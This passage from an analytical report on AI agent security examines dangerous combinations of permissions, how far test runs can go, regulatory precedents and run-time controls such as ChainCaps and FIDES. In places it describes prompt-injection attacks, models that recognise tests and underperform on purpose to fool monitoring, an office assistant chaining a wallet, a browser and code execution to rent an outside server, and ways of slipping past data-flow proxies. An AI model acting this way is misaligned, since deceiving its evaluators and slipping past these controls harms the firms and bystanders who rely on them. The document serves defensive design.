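(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

An assistant that does 27 tasks a day will do about 10,000 in a year. The 300 clean runs are consistent with up to about 100 of those tasks being harmful. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering that upper limit to one harmful run in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

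Even a few hundred runs of a long task can be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Office tasks are much shorter, but a firm that repeats its tests after every update will still have to limit how many runs it does.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the agent's later work. Repeating one spreadsheet task three hundred times reveals little about how the assistant will behave when a supplier's website is broken. Prompt injection is even harder to sample, because attackers don't choose their text at random. As the exploits against GPT-5.1 showed, an attacker can revise a failed attack until it works. A test needs people who try to revise their attacks in the same way, but even their success rate doesn't estimate how often real attackers will succeed.

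An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI's trends report says models can sometimes distinguish testing from ordinary use. They can also underperform on purpose when instructed to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. AISI had not caught any model doing this unprompted during a test, but its detection methods became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model doing a complex task with tools.

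If an agent behaves better in tests than in real use, more test runs won't help, because they measure only its behaviour in tests. A clean result is then much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, though a dangerous result is still informative, since an agent that rents a server in a test can evidently rent one. More realistic tests can reduce the problem, but a firm can't know whether they are realistic enough.

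Some checks don't depend on the agent's behaviour. A tester can try to pay a hosting company from the wallet, or open an outside connection from the container, without running the model. If the wallet rejects the payment, it will reject the same payment from the agent. A closure computed from composition rules doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour either.

### Who bears the doubt

A firm will often have to decide whether to grant a set of permissions that nobody has tested and that matches no known danger. It can allow such sets by default, or refuse them until somebody has examined them.

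Let p now be the probability that the set leads to serious harm within a year, H the cost of that harm, and B the value of the work the firm gives up by refusing. Allowing the set has an expected loss of pH, and refusing it costs B. If these are the only choices:

- allowing the set is better when pH < B
- refusing it is better when pH > B

Suppose the office assistant's work is worth $2,000 a year and a misused server would cost $100,000. The firm should then allow the set of permissions only if the probability of harm in a year is below 2%.

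The firm's third choice is to pay for an examination. If the examination costs C and is always right, the firm gives up the agent's work only when the set of permissions is dangerous, so its expected loss is C + pB. The table uses the same invented figures and an examination that costs $500.

| Probability of harm | Allow without examining | Refuse without examining | Examine, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
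| 1% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $520 |
| 5% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $600 |

Refusing a set of permissions until someone has examined it is therefore sensible when the examination takes little effort and is reliable. This rule is better than allowing the set without an examination when C is less than p(H − B), and better than refusing it permanently when C is less than (1 − p)B.

The best objection to allowing unexamined sets is that often a set has no known danger only because nobody has looked for one. Experience can even mislead a firm. It might run several assistants, each with three of the four permissions, for years without trouble, and conclude that mailboxes, wallets and containers are harmless. Under rules 1 and 2, it could infer nothing from that experience about an assistant with all four. The firm may also leave some of the harm out of H, because if a program on the rented server attacks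 strangers, they suffer much of the harm while the firm keeps the benefit of the assistant's work.

The best objection to refusing unexamined sets of permissions is that an examination may never settle the doubt. In the example, the firm wants a yearly probability of harm below 2%. At 10,000 runs a year, that requires a rate of about two harmful runs in a million, and showing that by testing would take roughly 1.5 million runs without harm. A firm that insisted on this proof would in effect refuse every agent. Its employees might then connect their own agents to the firm's systems without asking.

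The objection succeeds against a rule that demands proof of safety from test runs alone. It is weaker if the firm accepts an examination of what the agent can reach. Computing a closure takes almost no effort once somebody has written the rules, so the firm can require it for every set of permissions. It can then reserve whole-agent tests for sets that include a general-purpose permission or that could cause harm the firm can't reverse. For an assistant that only reads public pages and drafts text, H is small, and an untested set is usually acceptable.

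### Precedents from nature conservation and chemicals

European nature law already places the burden of doubt on whoever wants approval. The EU's 1992 Habitats Directive protects a network of natural sites. Article 6(3) requires an assessment of any plan or project likely to have a significant effect on one of these sites, either individually or "in combination with other plans or projects". Authorities may approve the plan or project only after establishing that it will not damage the site's integrity. In a 2004 case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the European Court of Justice held that no reasonable scientific doubt about this may remain.

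The equivalent for agents is incremental review in which the reviewer refuses a permission if serious doubt remains. Order is a problem here too, because a project that is harmless on its own may fail the review if earlier projects have already used up what the site can bear.

The directive makes this strict standard workable by limiting where it applies. A factory far from any protected site and unlikely to affect one doesn't need the assessment. Article 6(4) also lets a government approve a damaging project for overriding reasons of public interest if there is no alternative and the government compensates for the damage. A firm could likewise apply the strict standard only where an agent might reach something the firm especially wants to protect, and require a named manager to justify any exception.

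Chemical regulators face a different version of the problem. They usually set a safe exposure for each substance separately, but people and wildlife encounter many substances at once, in mixtures that nobody has tested. The mixture assessment factor, which the European Commission has considered adding to EU chemicals law, would leave a margin for this. Regulators would divide each substance's safe level by a fixed number. If the number were ten, then ten substances, each at its reduced limit, would together amount to no more than one full safe dose:

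10 × 1/10 = 1

The method is useful because nobody has to know which substances will mix, but it depends on their effects roughly adding up. It does not guarantee protection against two substances that are harmless alone and highly toxic together, the chemical counterpart of a minimal dangerous set.

A similar margin can help with permissions that come in amounts, such as money, emails per day or records per query. Cutting the office assistant's wallet from $50 to $5 would stop it from paying $8 for a server. But the lower limit wouldn't help if the hosting company had a free tier, and some permissions, such as a login, can't be reduced this way. A margin is a useful addition where the firm has no rules for a combination, but it can't replace examining what the permissions do together.

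### What official guidance asks for

Governments began to issue guidance specifically for agents in 2026. In January, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents. The request gathers evidence but doesn't require any test of combined permissions. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, guidance it had issued with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

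The framework from Singapore's IMDA, launched in January and revised in May, recommends testing an agent's entire workflow as well as its final output, and testing agents both individually and together. It advises firms to repeat tests across varied data to catch rare behaviour, especially where the consequences would be serious. It also advises them to decide in advance which changes will require a new review, and to keep a central catalogue of all agents and their permissions.

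The framework's approach to risk is less suited to finding dangerous combinations. IMDA lists factors that raise the likelihood or impact of harm, including access to sensitive data, access to external systems and exposure to untrusted material, but it lists them separately. The May revision added system complexity, which IMDA says can arise from a combination of other factors. This factor would alert a reviewer to an agent with many tools and a lot of freedom, but it doesn't identify which permission to remove.

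One of IMDA's case studies describes a careful assessment that still considered each type of request separately. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored every type of IT support request on how severe a mistake would be, whether the firm could undo it, and whether a person could realistically supervise the task. Its agent handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. A reviewer should also ask what somebody could do with both. An impostor who obtained a new password and then wider access might copy confidential files, and cancelling the access afterwards would not undo the copying. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of the agent's decisions every two weeks, which might reveal the theft but probably too late to prevent it.

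IMDA also suggests an agent should not receive greater permissions than the person who authorises it. This prevents an employee from using an agent to get records the employee isn't allowed to see. It wouldn't stop the office assistant from renting a server, because any employee with a browser, an email address and a bank card can rent one too.

IMDA leaves the main decision to the firm, which must judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. But for individual actions, it recommends refusing by default if an agent attempts something new for which the firm has no approval policy, or if the person who should approve the action can't be reached.

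## Grants with conditions that hold while the agent runs

A reviewer who can only approve or refuse a permission has to predict everything the agent might do with it. In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can do this for combinations of tools. An agent chooses its next call based on the wording of the user's request and the results of earlier calls, so an unsafe sequence may not be recognisable until it happens. A reviewer can instead attach a condition to the permission and have other software enforce it while the agent runs. For example, the reviewer could give the agent a wallet that can pay only three named shops.

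Something other than the agent has to enforce the conditions, because the agent may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, the payment service would enforce a spending threshold, and the network would block unapproved destinations. A second model can review the agent's actions and flag doubtful ones, but OpenAI says this kind of advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

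### The main kinds of condition

A cap limits an amount, such as dollars per month or emails per hour. It works well against harm that grows with the amount, as when an agent gets stuck in a loop and keeps reordering paper. It works poorly against harm that a single small action can cause. A destination list, which limits where money, messages or data can go, is more precise.

A firm can also tie authority to one task. In OpenAI's description, each new task gets a token that records its purpose and scope, and the agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that cover a particular resource and action. Access can outlast the task, because a credential already issued to another service may remain valid until it expires or someone revokes it.

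Iyer and Suresh Babu propose hiding risky tools until the task needs them and a trusted step has authorised their use. An agent summarising an email isn't given the tool for sending one, and an agent replying to an email gets it only after the software has confirmed the recipient. They tested seven models with 240 attempted prompt injections each. When the software considered only whether a tool was useful for the task, the injected text led to a high-risk call in 25% of attempts. Requiring authorisation as well reduced this to zero, because an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. The protection fails if injected text can forge the confirmation.

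Approval before an irreversible act, such as a payment or a deletion, lowers the agent's maximum completed effect, provided that the approver pays attention.

An agent can also give up one permission when it receives another. *Agents Rule of Two* describes a one-way switch for an agent that starts by researching on the open internet with no access to private data. When it needs the company's internal systems, it gains access to them and loses the ability to communicate externally. It may have picked up a malicious instruction during its research, and it can now read private data, but it can't send that data out.

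This switch works because an agent has to read data before it can send it. The steps in renting a server can happen in either order. Suppose the office assistant must give up code execution before it receives the wallet. It can write its program first, keep the text, then pay for a server and paste the program in through the browser. If it must give up the wallet before it receives code execution, it can pay for the server first. Neither switch prevents the outcome, because each step leaves behind something the assistant can use later.

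### Following the data

ChainCaps attaches conditions to data. Each piece of data carries a list of the places it may go, and the list can shrink as the agent works but never grow. The software is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and passes requests and results back and forth. It works as follows:

1. Before the run, someone writes a description of each tool, called a manifest. It states where data from the tool's sources may go, what outside effects the tool can have, and an upper limit on where its output may go.
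2. When the agent reads a file or a web page, the proxy attaches the list for that source.
3. When a tool combines several pieces of data, the proxy gives the result only those places that appear on every input's list and within the tool's own limit.
4. Before a call that has an outside effect, the proxy works out which data contributed to it. It blocks the call unless the destination is on all of their lists, or the call comes with a signed exception that works only once.

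Suppose an agent compares a firm's salaries with a pay survey on a public website. The salary file may go only to the user's screen and the personnel folder, but the survey may go anywhere.

| Data | User's screen | Personnel folder | Outside email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public pay survey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | Yes | No |

If the summarising tool's own limit allows all three places, the list for the summary is the intersection of three sets:

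{screen, folder, email} ∩ {screen, folder} ∩ {screen, folder, email} = {screen, folder}

The agent can show the summary to the user but can't email it to a supplier. Rewriting or translating the summary doesn't remove this restriction, because each new version inherits the shorter list. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy allows a call without an exception, every source that contributed to the call permitted that destination from the start.

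This is harder to apply to a language model because everything the model reads goes into one context, and the proxy can't trace which words led to a later sentence. ChainCaps therefore keeps one list for the whole context. Once the agent has read the salary file, the proxy would block even an email inviting a supplier to lunch. Starting a fresh session for each task reduced mistaken blocks from 45% to 20% on a set of difficult but harmless scenarios.

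Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks, with five models and three runs of each task. ChainCaps reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks, and the proxy added about 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call. The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the rates without ChainCaps don't describe ordinary office work.

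The results depended far more on the manifests than on the model. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack with manifests written by experts, 90.9% with manifests written from a checklist, and only 27.3% with naive manifests. The naive manifests also let the agent finish only half of its harmless tasks. The test may have been small, since 90.9% and 27.3% match 10 and 3 out of 11, but the gap is wide.

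The guarantee covers only data movements the proxy can observe. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a shell or a script, for instance by writing a program that handles the data later. The proxy then receives a request to run the program but can't track what the program does. ChainCaps also relies on accurate manifests, so a malicious tool can defeat it by leaving an effect out of its manifest. It doesn't cover information that travels through a model's internal state either.

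### FIDES and CaMeL

Two designs from 2025 already tracked data in this way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which gives data two labels. One records whether an outsider could have written the data, and the other records who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

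FIDES already combined permitted readers by intersection. ChainCaps replaces readers with operations and places, such as writing to one folder or sending to one web address, and it needs no changes to the agent. Jiang and colleagues argue that a system of single labels would need 2^m labels to distinguish every subset of m destinations, or 1,024 labels for ten. The objection is fair for a scale running from "public" to "secret", but FIDES can use sets. When they replayed recorded GPT-5.1 runs, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attack traces and the FIDES-style rule blocked 16.1%. However, they modelled FIDES with single labels and say they didn't rebuild the full system, so the comparison doesn't establish that ChainCaps protects better than FIDES.

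FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It stores the text in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a question about it. If the planning model needs to know whether any of three emails asks for a meeting, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker who controls one of the emails can then make the answer wrong but can't pass a new instruction to the planning model.

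Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with prompt injections hidden in the material. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts exclude cases they judged to be scored wrongly by the benchmark, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Banking tasks completed | Messaging tasks completed |
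|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, rules enforced | 0 | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 0 | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Enforcing the rules stopped the attacks on both agents. The envelopes allowed some of the work that the rules had blocked, but FIDES still completed only about half of these tasks. On travel tasks it did worse than the ordinary agent under the same rules, partly because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. The gap was smaller with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1.

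CaMeL, the other 2025 design, has the model write its whole plan as a small program before it sees any untrusted data. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the program is written in a restricted form of Python, and CaMeL checks each tool call based on where its data came from. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the main difference from FIDES is that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL therefore doesn't suit a task such as carrying out whatever is on a to-do list, because the agent can't plan until it has read the list. FIDES lets the agent read the untrusted data, then treats the whole context as untrusted and restricts what the agent can do next.

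FIDES, like ChainCaps, controls only explicit movement of data. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and books a large meeting room only if the report recommends redundancies. The booking contains no words from the report, but a colleague who knows the arrangement can tell from the booking that the report recommends redundancies. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning nearly every visible action after an agent has read something secret.

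### A check at the gate and another during the run

The design by Schneider and colleagues checks an agent's tools as a group before the session, then monitors the data the agent reads. Each tool's policy states the highest sensitivity level of the data it handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether the tool can send data outside, whether its data must stay inside, and where on the network it may run.

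Before the session, a program combines these policies by taking the strictest value of each. It refuses the set of tools if any tool handles Confidential data or higher and any tool can send data outside. The default mode also requires every tool to be cleared for the most sensitive data in the set. During the session, the system looks up the label of each file or record when the agent opens it. The session's sensitivity can rise but never fall. If the agent reads data that must stay inside and then tries to use a tool that can send data outside, the system ends the session.

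Checking the whole set of tools matters because some conflicts don't appear in any pair. Suppose one tool can send data outside the firm, a second handles Internal data, and a third carries a rule against data leaving the firm. Under the more permissive mode of Schneider and colleagues' rules, each pair passes but the three together fail. This is an exception to their claim that such conflicts can happen only with network locations.

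In the catalogue of 32 tools, the default mode blocked 95.5% of the possible triples of policies and the permissive mode blocked 60.5%, both higher than the rates for pairs. The default mode allowed only pairs of policies at the same level of sensitivity, so these rates mostly reflect how the researchers labelled the tools. The email policy was incompatible with every other policy in both modes, so an agent couldn't look something up in the company wiki and email the answer. Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a firm can correct a mistaken refusal by refining the policy but can't undo a leak.

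They demonstrate the second check on three scenarios but don't measure how many attacks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. In one scenario, an agent queries product prices and then salaries, and the system ends the session when the agent tries to upload a file. Going by the catalogue's labels, the first check would have refused all three sessions in either mode, including the harmless one, because each combines a tool rated Confidential with one that sends data outside. The scenarios therefore don't show how the two checks would work together.

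### Conditions for the office assistant

The first check would refuse the office assistant under the catalogue's labels, because they rate its code tool as Confidential and its web tool as outgoing. It would also refuse any other agent that can run code and open a web page. But the assistant's container starts empty and its mailbox is new, so the firm could reasonably label all of the assistant's tools Public, and the set would then pass. The catalogue has no payment tool, but a wallet that handles no sensitive data would pass as well. While the assistant rents its server, it reads only a public website, its own confirmation message and a program it wrote, so the session stays at Public throughout and nothing stops the assistant.

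ChainCaps would allow the rental for the same reason if its manifests restricted only confidential data. Adding a tool can only tighten the rules on where data may go, but it can still let the agent do more. Rules about confidential data also don't stop the invoice agent that renews a contract, an agent that sends spam, or one that misreads a message and pays the wrong company.

FIDES's trust label can prevent some of these harms because it applies even when nothing is secret. If the assistant reads a supplier's page containing an instruction to rent a server, its context becomes untrusted and a person must approve the payment. The label doesn't help if the assistant mistakenly decides on its own to rent the server, since FIDES assumes that the planning model is trustworthy. Reading the hosting company's website might not trigger the approval rule either. When Kolluri and colleagues tested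 browsing agents, they treated a site's own buttons and text boxes as trusted and only its users' posts as untrusted.

The firm can do better by restricting actions directly.

| Condition | Step it blocks | What the firm gives up | Still works if the hosting company has a free tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wallet pays only named shops | Paying for the server | Purchases from a new shop until someone adds it | No |
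| A person approves each payment | Paying for the server, if the person notices | A few minutes for each purchase | No |
| The mailbox accepts mail only from named suppliers | Receiving the confirmation link | Email from a new supplier until someone adds it | Yes |
| The browser submits forms only to named sites | Signing up | Enquiries and orders on other sites | Yes |

Under rules 1 and 2, the list of shops breaks the chain while restricting the assistant's work the least, because the assistant rarely buys anything and can still search the whole web and write to anyone. The named shops have to be ordinary stationers, not general marketplaces.

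If the hosting company offers a free tier, the mail restriction becomes the least disruptive condition that works. If the assistant can also get another mailbox through the web, only the limit on forms still works, and it disrupts the firm's work more because comparing suppliers often involves sending enquiries. That limit also has to cover any network connection the container has.

### Approval fatigue

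People can manage approving a few purchases a month, but if a firm asks them to approve every form and email, they will soon click without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because most of the requests were probably safe.

The dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its August 2026 study are better evidence. Hyrax, a software blog that relays Anthropic's figures, reports that developers blocked about 17% of them early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline could be due to differences between the developers who had the longest sessions and the rest. Anthropic's automated check blocked commands at a steady rate regardless of session length.

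Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure safety, but it suggests that they read a plan more carefully than a single command. The firm could therefore have someone approve the plan "buy toner from this shop, for up to 40 dollars" once, instead of approving the form, the email and the payment separately.

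A sandbox avoids most permission prompts because the agent can't take dangerous actions inside it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability.

Data-flow rules can also reduce the number of approval prompts. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini could complete without human approval. An ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%. An agent with simple data-flow rules, which needed approval only for actions that broke a rule, completed 35.5%. FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model takes the rules into account to avoid breaking them, completed 59.1%.

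Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a piece of data. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring an action that the agent may take only on trusted instructions. The person can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This requires less of their attention, but if they overlook a malicious item, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

The study assumes that a person who receives a request would recognise and stop any action caused by an attack, but the developers in Anthropic's study mostly didn't. A firm should therefore treat an approval step as a weaker barrier than a wallet that can't pay the hosting company. Data-flow rules can't replace every approval, though. As Kolluri and colleagues point out, an action can satisfy all of those rules and still result from the model misunderstanding its task.

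### Whether run-time checks can replace the gate

If software could check every action against a correct rule, a firm could give an agent any permission and rely on the checks. Experiments with FIDES and ChainCaps support part of this idea. The agents in them held combinations of permissions that a cautious reviewer would have refused, and almost none of the attacks succeeded.

Yet someone has to write the manifest of rules before the agent runs, and naive manifests let through almost three-quarters of the attacks. The writer must decide which effects matter and where data may go, much the same judgement a reviewer makes before granting permissions.

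Run-time checks can stop the assistant from uploading its program, but once the program is running on an outside machine, the firm's wallet, proxy and browser no longer control it. Blocking a late step can also leave the results of earlier steps in place. If the wallet blocks payment for the server, the assistant still has its hosting account and can use it if the hosting company later introduces a free tier.

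Conditions therefore let the gate safely grant more. A reviewer can treat "a wallet that pays only three stationers" as a different permission from "a wallet" and compute the closure with it. The restricted wallet can't supply the money that rule 2 requires, so the full set of four permissions is safe under rules 1 and 2, and the firm can approve all the assistant's duties.

The reviewer also has to check that the agent can't remove the condition. Suppose the wallet provider lets its customer change the list of shops by clicking a link in an email, and the firm registered the wallet to the assistant's mailbox. The assistant could then add the hosting company to the list. The firm should register the wallet to an employee's mailbox that the assistant can't read.
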